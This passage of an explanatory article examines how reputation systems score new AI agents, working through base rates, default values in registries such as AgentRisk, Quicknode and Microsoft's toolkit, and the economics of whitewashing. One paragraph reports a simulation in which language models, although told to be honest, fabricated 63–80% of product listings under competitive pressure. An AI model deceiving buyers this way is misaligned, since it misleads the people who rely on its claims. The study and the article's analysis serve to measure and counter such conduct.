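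The newcomer's bounds are so far apart because a small $W$ implies that agents differ greatly. With $W=2$ and $a=0.9$, the model gives a newcomer a 46% chance of succeeding in more than 99% of its jobs and a 5% chance of failing in more than half. That would suit a market where many agents are nearly perfect and a few are terrible.

If agents are more alike, $W$ should be larger. At $W=20$ the newcomer and the veteran still tie at 0.90, but their lower bounds are 0.77 and 0.81, so the veteran has lost nearly all of its advantage even though neither agent did anything to cause this. A newcomer's lower bound depends entirely on $W$ and $a$, so a buyer shouldn't read it as a finding about that agent.

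An operator with data on established agents can use it to estimate $W$. In this model, the standard deviation of true success rates across agents is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/(W+1)}$. With $a=0.9$, a standard deviation of 0.17 corresponds to $W=2$ and a standard deviation of 0.10 to $W=8$. The operator has to correct for luck first, because recorded success rates vary more than true ones. Even if every agent had a true success rate of 90%, their recorded rates after 20 jobs each would have a standard deviation of nearly 0.07.

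### Ranking by the mean, the lower bound or the upper bound

For a single job, a buyer who cares only about the average result should use the mean and ignore the uncertainty. The newcomer may be excellent or terrible, but averaged over those possibilities, its next job has the same 90% chance of going well as the veteran's. The buyer would need some other reason to prefer the veteran.

A long commitment is one good reason to prefer the lower bound. Suppose the buyer has to choose one agent for 100 jobs and cannot switch. The buyer can expect 90 good jobs from either agent, but the newcomer has a 5% chance of being an agent that fails more often than it succeeds, while the veteran's chance is negligible. A buyer who could not survive such a result should choose by the lower bound.

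The base rate may also be wrong. If the true base rate for newcomers is 0.6 instead of 0.9, the newcomer's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, while the veteran's falls only to 0.87. Ranking by the lower bound gives some crude protection against this mistake, because the operator calculates the newcomer's bound from the same doubtful base rate.

The lower bound favours agents that already have a record, including mediocre ones. If every buyer used it, newcomers would be stuck in the cold-start deadlock.

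Ranking by the upper bound has the opposite effect. It seems reckless, but it makes sense for a buyer who has many small jobs and can switch agents at any time. Suppose this buyer tries the newcomer once and keeps it only if the job goes well. The first job has the same 90% chance of success as with the veteran. If it goes well, the newcomer's score rises to $2.8/3$, or 0.93. If it goes badly, the buyer moves to the veteran at 0.90. On average, later jobs succeed 93% of the time:

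$$0.9 \times 0.933 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.93$$

A buyer who tries the newcomer can expect about 93 successes over 100 jobs, compared with 90 from using the veteran throughout. Trying the newcomer is better here because the buyer knows less about it and may discover that it is excellent, whereas one more job with the veteran would teach the buyer little.

The calculation assumes that the base rate is right, that the buyer can tell a good job from a bad one, and that the loss from a bad job is no larger than the gain from a good one. It also assumes that the newcomer isn't behaving well only to win a larger job later. Almoaber (2015), in *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluation Using a Trust Certificate Model*, warns that trying unknown agents carries a high risk, may take many attempts to find a good partner, and may be unsuitable for high-value work. Upper-bound ranking is therefore a reasonable way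 to choose an agent to translate a paragraph, but a poor way to choose one to manage a bank account.

Ranking by the upper bound also rewards anyone who creates identities in bulk, because a marketplace would put every new identity at the top of its list, even if one principal had registered hundreds of them. A whitewasher's new identity would go to the top too. Ranking by the mean reduces this problem, but 0.90 is still a generous score for a blank profile if bad agents can return under new names as often as they like.

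### Which agents count as comparable

So far the example has used an arbitrary base rate of 0.9. Few published reputation systems for web services (programs that other software can call over the internet) deal with newcomers in any detail. *Estimating the Reputation of Newcomer Web Services Using a Regression-Based Method* (Tibermacine, Tibermacine and Cherif, 2018) reports that systems with a default usually give every newcomer the same score, such as 0, 0.5 or the maximum. Choosing any of these scores assumes something about how newcomers behave, and that assumption may not have been checked.

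To measure the base rate, an operator has to decide which agents a newcomer resembles. Take an invented registry with 10,000 registrations. Only 2,000 of these agents answer requests, and of those, 1,200 would do a typical job properly. Another way to count is to look at the 500 agents that have completed a sale, 450 of which did the work well. (For simplicity, each agent here either does its jobs well or does not.)

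| Comparison group | Agents | Agents that do the job well | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All registrations | 10,000 | 1,200 | 0.12 |
| Live agents | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 |
| Agents that have completed a sale | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |

The same newcomer can start with a score of 0.12, 0.60 or 0.90. A buyer who would lose as much from a failed job as they would gain from a successful one needs a success rate above 0.5, so they would reject the newcomer at 0.12 and hire it at 0.60 or 0.90.

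The first figure is low mainly because most registrations are placeholders. Placeholders can neither do a job nor steal data, so a buyer can learn very little from them about how working agents behave. If the buyer can send a test request and get a reply, the newcomer belongs with the live agents. The figure for agents with a completed sale is too high for a newcomer. Buyers chose those 500 from the 2,000, probably avoiding some that looked unreliable, and a newcomer has not been through that selection.

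A better group is agents doing their first jobs. The operator would look up the first monitored job of every agent that joined in, say, the last six months, and count how many went well. The count has to include agents that have since disappeared, because leaving them out would remove many of the failures. This group is still biased if buyers gave first jobs only to the most promising newcomers. A registry could measure the base rate without that bias by assigning some first jobs at random.

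*RATEWeb* (Malik and Bouguettaya, 2009) proposes a reputation framework in which web services join communities, each covering one area of business, such as car dealers or insurers. Whoever runs a community can set a minimum reputation for members and separate requirements for new ones. Communities would make natural comparison groups, since a new insurance agent probably has more in common with other insurance agents than with a weather service. But narrow groups give less precise base rates, and a rate of 0.9 from 20 agents could easily be off by 0.1 either way. A broader group gives a more precise rate, but its members are less similar to the new agent. Evidence about an agent's owner or underlying model can narrow the group further, but raises problems of its own.

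A base rate from human commerce may also be far too high for AI agents. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which language models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Although the models were explicitly instructed to be honest, under competitive pressure they had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, depending on the model, with each rate measured on 150 listings. The sales were simulated and the products imaginary, so the figures do not describe any existing market. If a real market had similar rates, though, the base rate for an honest listing would be closer to 0.3 than to 0.9. With $a=0.3$ and $W=2$, a newcomer scores 0.30 and the agent with 18 good and 2 bad jobs scores 0.85.

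In the same experiment, the models fabricated much less when fabrication lowered their reputation and reduced their sales, and they received a short prompt to reconsider what might have caused the loss. A base rate therefore depends on the agents' incentives. An operator who introduces a penalty for false claims should measure the base rate again, because the old one comes from agents that faced no such penalty.

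### Estimating the base rate from complaints

Most operators cannot see which jobs went well, so they have to work from complaints. Yang and colleagues model the complaint rate as a mixture of misled buyers who complain and satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. In numbers chosen for illustration, half of all buyers are misled, 40% of misled buyers complain, and 5% of satisfied buyers complain too. The complaint rate is then

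$$0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.225$$

An operator who counts every sale without a complaint as a success would set the base rate at 0.775, when the true figure is 0.50. If the operator knows the two complaint probabilities, 0.40 and 0.05, it can find the correct share of misled buyers by subtracting 0.05 from the complaint rate of 0.225 and dividing by the difference between the two probabilities, which gives 0.5.

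The rate of mistaken complaints is the easier of the two to estimate. Yang and colleagues suggest taking it from the sellers with the fewest complaints, assuming those sellers are honest and their complaints are noise. This works only while nearly honest sellers are the largest group in the market. To learn how often misled buyers complain, the operator needs to know the truth about some sales, for instance by buying from a sample of sellers and checking the goods.

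### A starting score that follows the market

A fixed base rate goes out of date when the mix of agents changes. In a separate 2009 article, Malik and Bouguettaya proposed two ways for a system of web services to give newcomers a starting reputation. Tibermacine, Tibermacine and Cherif summarise and criticise both in *Regression-Based Bootstrapping of Web Service Reputation Measurement* (2015).

The first approach bases the starting score on the current rate of malicious behaviour. In the simplest version, if 10% of recent transactions were malicious, a newcomer would start at 0.9, and if a wave of fraud raised that share to 40%, the next newcomer would start at 0.6. In the second approach, either newcomers can buy a default score from whoever runs the community, or established services with high reputations test them for a short period. Tibermacine and colleagues object that those testers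 would have a lot of influence, and somebody would have to establish that they were trustworthy.

They object that the adaptive method rewards or punishes a newcomer for something unrelated to that newcomer. This is true of every base rate, and a system with no information about an individual has to use information about a group. A more serious problem is that the calculation mixes established agents' transactions with newcomers'. Imagine that established agents do 950 of the last 1,000 jobs and act maliciously in 2% of them, while newcomers do the other 50 and act maliciously in 40%. The overall rate is 3.9%, so an adaptive system would start newcomers at 0.96 when the right figure for them is 0.60. Measuring the rate in newcomers' jobs alone fixes this but leaves a smaller sample.

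Tibermacine and colleagues prefer to predict each newcomer's score from its measurable qualities, such as response time, availability and how well its developer documented it. They took 409 real web services with such measurements, trained a regression model on about 90% of them and treated the other 41 as newcomers. The predictions for these 41 were off by an average of 0.27 points on a ten-point scale. Raising the share of malicious raters from 10% to 30% hardly changed the error.

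This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers simulated the ratings, although the services were real. They used a formula that combined the same quality measurements, then added variation for differences of opinion and for malicious raters. The regression therefore had to recover a relationship that the researchers had built into the data. The simulated reputations also varied little between services. Judging by the spread in the published regression output, giving every newcomer the average reputation would have been off by only about 0.47. The model did better than this base rate, which was already fairly good.

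Measured qualities also best predict the properties that matter least here. Fast responses and good documentation may well predict client satisfaction, but nobody has shown that they predict honest handling of client data, and a fraudulent principal can also produce good documentation.

### How long the base rate matters

Leaving out the base rate is as much a choice as setting it to 0.9 or 0.5, so it doesn't answer a sceptic who says the starting score is arbitrary and reflects the operator's taste. A marketplace that shows blank scores at the bottom of its list treats newcomers as if their success rate were 0. One that waits for the first rating and then shows a plain average has set $W$ to 0, so an agent with one good job scores 1.00 and ranks above an agent with 999 good jobs out of 1,000.

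The better answer to the sceptic is that the base rate is open to checking and loses influence as evidence comes in. Its share of the score's weight is the uncertainty, $W/(n+W)$ after $n$ outcomes:

| Outcomes on record | $W=2$ | $W=10$ | $W=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 29% | 67% | 91% |
| 20 | 9% | 33% | 71% |
| 100 | 2% | 9% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

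Two operators who choose base rates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a newcomer scores that differ by 0.40. After the same 20 outcomes, the difference is less than 0.04 with $W=2$ but still 0.29 with $W=50$. The base rate's share of the score falls to 5% after $19W$ outcomes, which is 38 for $W=2$ and 950 for $W=50$.

A large $W$ also lets bad newcomers keep getting hired for longer. If buyers require a score of at least 0.8 and newcomers start at 0.9, one bad first job takes a newcomer to 0.60 when $W=2$, and buyers stop hiring it. When $W=20$, the score falls to 0.86, then 0.82, then 0.78, so the agent can let down three clients before buyers stop hiring it. But with $W=2$, a good agent that is unlucky in its first job also loses its customers at once.

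If the system gives older outcomes less weight, the base rate never stops affecting the score. Jøsang and Ismail multiply the weight of each past outcome by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever a new one arrives, so that the score can follow changes in behaviour. With a factor of 0.9, the combined weight of all outcomes never exceeds 10, however many jobs the agent completes, so with $W=2$ the base rate always keeps at least a sixth of the total weight. Reducing the weight of old outcomes makes sense for AI agents, whose owners may replace the underlying software at any time, but it means the base rate has to be accurate even for agents with long track records.

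The figures in the table also depend on outcomes arriving, and the starting score affects whether they do. Suppose again that buyers require 0.8, and that a new agent would do 95% of its jobs well. One registry uses a base rate of 0.85 and another uses 0.75, both with $W=2$. In the first registry, the agent finds work and reaches 0.975 after ten good jobs. In the second, it starts below the threshold, gets no jobs and stays at 0.75 indefinitely. Twenty outcomes would have made the initial difference of 0.10 irrelevant, but the agent in the second registry never gets the jobs that would produce them.

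If the base rate is too high, new agents get jobs and the results provide evidence of the error, but a base rate that is too low can prevent the jobs that would correct it. This is a reason to check low starting scores especially carefully, but not to set them high, since the clients who supply the correcting evidence bear the losses. Scores that are too high may also be slow to correct. Yang and colleagues assume in their model that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so that a misled buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. They chose this figure rather than measuring it, but if the effect is real, a high starting score reduces the number of complaints that would show it is too high.

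Agents stay close to the base rate for longer in some markets than in others. Xie and Lui (2020) use a new provider's "ramp up time" as one of two measures of a reputation system's efficiency. Current registries would do badly on that measure, since most of their agents have no feedback. For a working agent without feedback, the formula returns the base rate the operator chose.

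## How registries and their users fill in missing data

The uncertainty formula works best when an operator chooses the base rate deliberately and shows how much of the score depends on it. In working software, the starting score may instead come from a default in a configuration file or a special rule for dividing by zero. The software fills the newcomer's empty field with a value, combines it with other values, and perhaps rescales the total. A buyer or gateway then compares the result with a threshold but cannot tell from the number that data was missing.

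A hypothetical system rates agents from 0 to 5 on four equally weighted dimensions. One agent has a measured score of 4.5 on one dimension and no measurements on the other three. A buyer requires a score of 3.5.

| What the software does with the three missing values | Score | Buyer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Counts each as 0 | 1.1 | Reject |
| Counts each as 2.5 | 3.0 | Reject |
| Leaves them out and averages the rest | 4.5 | Hire |
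| Counts each as 5, because nobody has reported a problem | 4.9 | Hire |

Real scoring systems have used all four rules, sometimes more than one in the same formula.

### A default that outweighed the data

AgentRisk, a company that publishes scores for AI agents, described in 2026 how its first scoring engine failed. The engine gave every dimension without data a value of 2.5 and counted that value towards the total. AgentRisk had no real data for 98% of the dimensions. Of the 974,000 agents it rated, 84.6% scored between 2.0 and 2.9, and none scored above 4.0.

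An agent's score stays close to the default when little of it depends on data. If 2% of the score depends on data and the rest on a default of 2.50, a measured value of 4.5 raises the score only to 2.54. A buyer who required 3.0 would have rejected at least 84.6% of the agents, and a buyer who required 2.0 would have accepted nearly all of them, so neither would have learned much about any particular agent.

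The engine also made the problem harder to see by adding a small offset to the default, computed from a hash of the agent's identifier (a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier). One agent might score 2.3 and another 2.7 because of the offset alone, and any list sorted by score would have put the second agent above the first every time. A tie would have been more useful, because a buyer can see that a tie contains no information.

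Another dimension, consistency, was supposed to reward agents that had been active for a long time, but the engine calculated activity from the dates in AgentRisk's own records. AgentRisk had imported all of the agents in one batch, so each had the same creation date and update date, and the engine calculated zero days of activity for all of them.

These figures come from AgentRisk alone, and they aren't fully consistent. Its score bands from 2.0 upwards already add up to about 100%, yet it also reports that every agent from GitHub, a code-sharing site, scored 1.64. The general failure is still easy to believe, since it follows from the default and the amount of missing data.

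### Leaving the missing dimensions out

AgentRisk's new engine ignores dimensions without data and gives their weight to the others. In the example above, this raises the agent's score from 3.0 to 4.5. AgentRisk presents this as more honest, because the score is then based only on what the company knows.

Reweighting also involves an assumption about the missing values. It gives the same score as filling each blank with the average of the measured dimensions, so an agent measured only for reliability, at 4.5, is in effect given 4.5 for security as well. Its overall score of 4.5 then puts it ahead of an agent measured at 4.2 on all four dimensions, whereas under the old default it scored 3.0 and ranked below that agent.

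Which rule is more accurate depends on how closely the dimensions are related. If reliable agents are usually also secure, a high reliability score is some evidence of security, and reweighting may be roughly right. If the two are unrelated, the average security score of comparable agents is a better guess. An operator could compare the rules by taking agents with complete data, hiding three of their four values, and checking which rule comes closer to the true total.

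Reweighting also rewards principals for hiding weaknesses. An agent with measured values of 4.5 and 2.0 scores 3.25. If its principal can prevent the second measurement, the score rises to 4.5. Under the old default, preventing it would have raised the score only from 2.9 to 3.0.

AgentRisk rightly gives an agent with no measured dimensions, such as Agent A, a "Data Collection in Progress" label instead of a number. The agent with one measurement out of four still needs something similar, such as a note beside the 4.5 explaining that there is no data for three quarters of the weight.

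The company also checked which profile information was worth using. It kept the length of the agent's description, whether the profile listed any source sites (72% did) and the platform the agent came from. It disabled others, such as the agent's category, because they did not distinguish agents from one another in its data.

This check shows only which signals distinguish agents from one another, not whether those signals predict conduct. To find out whether description length does, AgentRisk would have to compare it with how agents later behaved in monitored jobs.

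The same problem affects another part of the repair, which ranks agents against others on the same platform to make small differences more visible. The 250,000 agents on ERC-8004 chains had scores around 2.19, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If those scores follow a bell curve, agents at 2.13 and 2.25 would be at the 16th and 84th percentiles, so ranking would make a trivial difference look decisive. AgentRisk plans to skip this step where the variation is probably noise, which it judges by entropy, a measure of how varied the scores are. But random offsets also vary, so high entropy doesn't show that the differences are meaningful.

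AgentRisk wrote its account before recalculating the scores, so it gives targets instead of results. It aims to reduce the share of agents scoring between 2.0 and 2.9 to 55–65%, and to have 8–15% score above 3.5. Larger random offsets could also produce this wider spread, so the list could look more informative without being so.

### When no reports count as a perfect record

Some formulas give a newcomer high marks because nothing bad has happened yet. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* scores ERC-8004 agents in its explorer from 0 to 100. The score is 50% average feedback, 20% "Sybil resistance", 15% "reliability" and 15% validation. Sybil resistance is the number of different clients divided by the number of reviews, and reliability is the share of reviews that clients have not withdrawn. On chains without a Validation Registry, the formula spreads validation's 15% over the other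 three parts.

Before version 1.1, the formula gave a newcomer 100 for having no repeat reviewers and 100 for having no withdrawn reviews. Its total was 35 on chains with a Validation Registry and 41 on chains without one. A buyer with a threshold of 40 would therefore have accepted an unknown agent on a chain without the registry but rejected an identical agent on a chain with it.

Quicknode now gives newcomers a score of 0, which removes the free points but makes the first review far too powerful. Quicknode's *Agent #34479* shows an agent on the Base chain with a single review, a rating of 85 from one client, and no services listed on its profile. Its score is

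$$0.5882 \times 85 + 0.2353 \times 100 + 0.1765 \times 100 \approx 91$$

The score is higher than the agent's only rating. The agent gets full marks for Sybil resistance because a single review can't come from a repeat client, and full marks for reliability because the client hasn't withdrawn the review. If the client had given it 0 out of 100, the same formula would have raised the agent's score from 0 to 41.

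On a chain that has a Validation Registry, the agent with one rating of 85 would score 78 instead of 91, because the formula there counts its missing validation as 0 instead of leaving it out. Missing feedback can also count as 0, so an agent with full marks on every validation but no feedback scores 50.

Quicknode publishes a confidence level next to the score. The level is "low" for any agent with fewer than five reviews and validations, and Quicknode tells users to ignore the score of such an agent. Agent #34479's confidence level is low, so a buyer who follows this advice will not be misled by its score. A marketplace that sorts by score alone would still rank it above an agent with a score of 88, 500 reviews from 400 clients and an average rating of 88.

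Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that controls what an agent may do, partly according to a trust score from 0 to 1,000. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* bases a quarter of that score on behaviour and gives an agent full marks for it if the system has detected no anomalies. The guide's formula doesn't account for whether the anomaly detector was running, so agents B and C would both get all 250 points, although nobody monitored C.

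### Starting scores in Microsoft's toolkit

For new agents, the guide avoids calculating a compliance rate from zero actions. It recommends a starting score based on where the agent came from:

| Origin of the agent | Starting score |
|---|---|
| Registered with a cryptographic identity and a verified sponsor | 600 |
| Moved over from an older system | 500 |
| Registered with a cryptographic identity but no sponsor | 450 |
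| Discovered running without registration | 200 |
| Created by a trusted agent | 70% of the parent's score |

Microsoft suggests three sets of score thresholds for deciding what an agent can do. Under the strictest set, meant for regulated industries, an agent that starts at 600 can read and write data on its first day. Under the set for ordinary companies, it can also send email. Under the most permissive set, for internal tools and experiments, it can deploy software as well, which requires 800 points under the strictest set.

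An unregistered agent gets a score of 200, which the guide classes as untrusted. The guide's table of trust levels recommends blocking or sandboxing such agents, but the suggested threshold for reading data in an ordinary company is also 200. If the gateway accepts scores equal to the threshold and the operator has not separately blocked untrusted agents, an unregistered agent can read company data.

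Other Microsoft sources give different starting points. In the source code of *agentmesh 3.2.2*, the toolkit's version for the Rust programming language, the default score for an unknown agent is 500. In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post, mosiddi (2026) wrote that new and untrusted agents start in Ring 3, the most restricted level, where they can only read data inside a sandbox. Ring 3 is for scores below 400, so an agent with the default score of 500 would be in Ring 2, which allows standard use of tools.

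The score and the rings belong to separate packages in the toolkit, so the blog post may describe a separate setting. Operators can change both. But someone who reads the post and installs the software may expect newcomers to start in a sandbox, even though the default score qualifies them for more access. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification from May, requires the versions in all five programming languages to follow the same rules. Until they do, operators should check the default in the version they have installed.

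A Japanese tutorial by volunteers at Microsoft, *Agent Governance Toolkit の Agent Trust によるエージェント信頼性管理*, shows how a default score can decide whether a new agent gets access. It is not official documentation, but it includes working code and its output. The program creates an agent, looks up its score in an empty file and gets the default of 500. The access rule blocks agents with scores below 500, so the new agent passes and looks up the weather in Tokyo. A rule that blocked scores of 500 or below would have blocked every new agent.

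After that first task, the program deducts 150 points for a simulated suspicious act, which leaves the agent with a score of 350, and the rule blocks it. If the operator then lost the file of scores, the lookup would return 500 again and the agent would regain access. The tutorial also suggests a safer arrangement where the operator explicitly gives new agents a score of 300 and raises it to 500 after a period of normal behaviour.

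### A ranking that puts newcomers last

Missing data can also turn into the worst possible score. *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)* (Hori, 2026) proposes ranking agents much as the PageRank algorithm ranks web pages. An agent scores high if other high-scoring agents delegate jobs to it and the jobs go well. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not itself a standard.

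Hori calculates an agent's raw score as

$$S_i = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_j \frac{S_j\, w_{ji}}{k_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $d$ is 0.85. The sum runs over the agents that have delegated jobs to agent $i$. For each of these clients, $S_j$ is its own raw score, $w_{ji}$ is a weight based on how well the jobs went, and $k_j$ is the number of agents it delegates to.

Nobody has delegated anything to a newcomer, so the sum is empty and the newcomer's raw score is $0.15/N$. If the weights can't be negative, no agent can score lower. The system then rescales all the scores by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. The lowest score becomes 0, so every newcomer gets 0.

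Suppose a market has 1,000 agents, where a newcomer has a raw score of 0.00015, an ordinary agent has 0.00315 and the top agent has 0.03015. After rescaling, the newcomer has 0, the ordinary agent 0.10 and the top agent 1. If the top agent's raw score later rises to 0.06015 and the ordinary agent's stays the same, the ordinary agent's rescaled score drops to 0.05. A buyer with a fixed threshold of 0.08 would then stop hiring the ordinary agent because another agent had become more popular.

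A newcomer may also tie with an agent that has failed every job. Hori's weighting counts a success as 1 and a failure as −0.5, and older jobs gradually lose influence. The draft doesn't specify how to normalise a negative total. If the software sets it to zero, an agent with ten failures gets the same score as one with no jobs. If the software keeps negative weights, failures can push an agent below newcomers.

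Hori withholds a newcomer's score until it has ten delegation records, so buyers don't see a zero. This is better than publishing a zero based on no records, but it may only postpone the problem. Suppose a newcomer does ten perfect jobs for a client that buys services and never sells any. No agent delegates to this client, so the client's own raw score is the minimum, 0.00015. Even if the client uses no other agent and its weight is 1, the newcomer's raw score rises only to about 0.00028. In the invented market, where the top agent's raw score is 0.03015, that rescales to 0.004, so the newcomer's first published score would be one of the worst.

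Hori also requires that some of a newcomer's jobs come from established agents before the newcomer gets a score. This makes it harder for Sybil identities to promote one another but worsens the cold-start deadlock. If a marketplace's software treats a withheld score as 0, newcomers again rank last.

### Keeping "unknown" as a separate answer

A system can avoid some of these problems by treating "unknown" as a separate category instead of a point on the scale. Etherscan, a service for looking up accounts and transactions on Ethereum, does this for addresses. Its *Reputation Reference* lists four codes, with 0 for "unknown", 1 for "OK", 2 for "caution" and 3 for "unsafe". The default is "unknown". "OK" means that the address probably belongs to a known or public entity, and is not an endorsement.

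The labels are clear, but the numeric codes are easy to misuse because higher codes mean more danger and "unknown" has the lowest code, 0. A program that accepts every address with a code below 2 accepts unknown addresses along with OK ones. A program that uses the codes to sort addresses from safest to most dangerous puts the unknown ones first. Developers need to check for 0 before comparing codes.

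ERC-8004 also lets a caller tell an unknown agent from a bad one. In the draft hosted by Ethereum, the summary function returns the number of matching reviews and their average. The draft does not specify the average when there are no reviews, but a whole-number field in this kind of contract can't be blank, so the caller gets some number unless the call fails. If that number is 0, only the count distinguishes an agent with no reviews from one that every client rated 0.

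A later version of the function returns the count, a summary value and the number of decimal places in that value. According to the documentation of *erc8004 0.4.0*, a software library for using the registries, the caller's list of reviewers can't be empty. A count of 0 therefore means that none of the listed reviewers left matching feedback, though others may have. If a program uses an agent's past clients as the list, the call will fail for a newcomer, which has none. A program that treats this error as a bad result will reject every newcomer.

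The *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) covers missing values in the most detail. It sets out trust rules for AGTP, a proposed communication protocol for agents. The version of 30 October 2026 is an individual Internet-Draft, like Hori's, and not a standard. Hood describes parts of it, including the scoring method, as placeholders.

Hood keeps an agent's identity separate from its conduct. Tier 1 is for agents with a cryptographically verified identity, Tier 2 is for agents that an organisation claims without proof, and Tier 3 is for experiments that must not run in production. If an agent's identity document doesn't state a tier, the server looks for one in the agent's registration record. If there is no such record, the server must put the agent in Tier 2 and attach a warning that verification is incomplete, unless the operator has set a different warning. Tier 2 agents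 can make basic queries but need a further certificate for anything more.

An unknown agent is therefore restricted but still usable. This default applies only when the field is empty. If an operator has written "Tier 1" in the document, the server keeps that value at this stage, so anyone who relies on it has to verify the identity.

Servers should include the agent's tier and any warning in every response. But older servers may leave out the warning even when the agent has one. Hood therefore forbids anyone who receives a Tier 2 response from treating a missing warning as clearance, unless they have checked that the server follows the current rules.

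The trust score is separate from the tier and runs from 0 to 1. Hood recommends a score between 0.40 and 0.60 for new agents with no history. A score of 0 is for agents positively identified as untrustworthy or with a seriously bad record, not unknown ones. As in the beta formula, though, a newcomer can have the same score as an agent with a long but mixed record. A newcomer meets a buyer's minimum of 0.5 if its issuer (the authority that calculates the score) starts agents at 0.6, but not if the issuer starts them at 0.4.

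An issuer can also publish a value for each dimension behind a score, marking a dimension "null" if it has no value for that agent. Hood's example has values of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85, a null for reputation among other agents, and an overall score of 0.78. The four known values average 0.83. The average would be 0.66 if the null counted as 0, and 0.76 if it counted as a neutral 0.5. Issuers may use any formula, so a buyer can tell which dimension is missing but not how its absence affected the overall score.

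A score can also count as missing because of its age. Hood requires every score to have a timestamp, and a buyer must treat a score without one as absent. Hood recommends a maximum age of 24 hours for reading information and 30 seconds for a payment. If a score is too old for its purpose, the buyer must not use it to decide what the agent may do. Hood leaves the next step to the buyer.

A buyer can undo careful defaults by treating every agent without a usable score as a newcomer. If the buyer gives all of these agents 0.5, an agent with a current score of 0.2 could do better by presenting an old identity document, because the buyer would discard the expired score and use 0.5 instead. To prevent this, the buyer has to distinguish agents that have never had a score from those whose score has expired, and ask the issuer for a fresh score in the second case.

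## Why cheap identities push starting scores down

An agent with a score of 0.2 can discard it by registering again under a new name. If newcomers start at 0.5, doing so raises its score. To discourage this practice, known as whitewashing, an operator can use a conservative start, which gives newcomers a lower score or fewer permissions than an average established agent has. Honest newcomers also start low, because the operator cannot tell them from whitewashers.

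### A game with free name changes

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that, in a simple model of an online community, no rule does much better than making newcomers accept poor treatment at first. In the model, a large population of players meets in random pairs each period, and each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both defect, neither gains anything. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate.

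After each period, newcomers replace a share $\alpha$ of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but a player can take a new name for free at any time and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

If names are permanent, a lenient rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everybody, including newcomers, except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A defector gains 1 point now and loses 2 in the next period, so a player does better by cooperating unless it is likely to leave first. The rule fails when players can easily change names, because a player can defect, take a new name and have others cooperate with it as a newcomer.

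Players could instead respond to any defection by all defecting forever. Defectors then can't escape punishment by changing names, and newcomers need not be penalized as long as everyone cooperates. But a single player who defects, maliciously or by mistake, ends cooperation permanently. Forgiving everyone after a few periods doesn't help in a large population, because somebody makes a mistake almost every period.

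The rule that still works when players make mistakes is what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. A random public signal determines the periods in which the established player defects.

How often it has to happen follows from what a cheat would lose. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 1 point. The cheat then has a probability of $1-\alpha$ of still being in the game next period, as a newcomer. If dues apply in that period, being a newcomer costs 2 points against an established player, who defects instead of cooperating. It costs 1 point against another newcomer, whom the cheat could have exploited under the old name. If dues apply in a share $q$ of periods, and ignoring mistakes, cheating doesn't pay when

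$$(1-\alpha)\,q\,\bigl[\,2(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\bigr] \ge 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q \ge \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)}$$

If a tenth of the players leave each period ($\alpha = 0.1$), dues have to apply about 58% of the time. A newcomer then earns about 1.05 points less in its first period than under full cooperation. On average, it later recovers half of that by exploiting newer arrivals. The average payoff is $1-\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, or 0.95 points per period instead of 1.

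The proof that other rules cannot do noticeably better has two steps. First, established players must earn enough more than newcomers, or somebody will defect and return under a new name. Second, the least wasteful way to create that gap is for established players to exploit newcomers, because part of what a newcomer loses then goes to someone else. Friedman and Resnick conclude that a slow start, in which newcomers play only for small stakes, is less efficient because it wastes value instead of transferring it. That conclusion may not carry over to AI agents, because everyone in the main model means well apart from occasional slips, so the model leaves out the benefit of limiting the damage a bad newcomer can do.

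In this equilibrium, players break the rule only by mistake. A player who does so starts again under a new name but is no more likely than anyone else to make another mistake, so newcomers behave about as well as established players. If an operator measured newcomers' base rate of good behaviour and put it into the scoring formulas, newcomers would start level with established agents. Whitewashing would then become profitable and the base rate would fall. The low starting score is meant to deter whitewashing rather than predict behaviour, so good behaviour by newcomers doesn't show that it is too harsh. An operator might do better to publish an honest estimate as the score and deter whitewashing through newcomers' permissions or payment terms.

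Human traders have given newcomers worse terms. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to established buyers at once.

### What a restart costs

Suppose an established agent earns $10 a period, a newcomer earns $2 a period for its first five periods, and a new identity costs $1. An agent that abandons its name gives up $8 in each of five periods and pays $1, so restarting costs $41. In general, if established agents earn $e$, newcomers earn $w$ for $N$ periods and an identity costs $k$, then

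$$R = N(e-w) + k$$

Suppose the agent can steal $30. If detection is certain, it would lose $41 to gain $30, so it stays honest. If the probability of detection is $d$, the expected loss is $41d$, which exceeds $30 only when $d$ is above about 73%.

| Newcomer's earnings per period | Cost of restarting | Detection needed to deter a $30 fraud | Earnings each honest newcomer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
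| $2 | $41 | 73% | $40 |
| $4 | $31 | 97% | $30 |
| $8 | $11 | Not possible | $10 |

In the last row, the fraud is profitable even if the agent is sure to be caught. Honest newcomers still lose $10 each, but their loss doesn't protect the market from this fraud.

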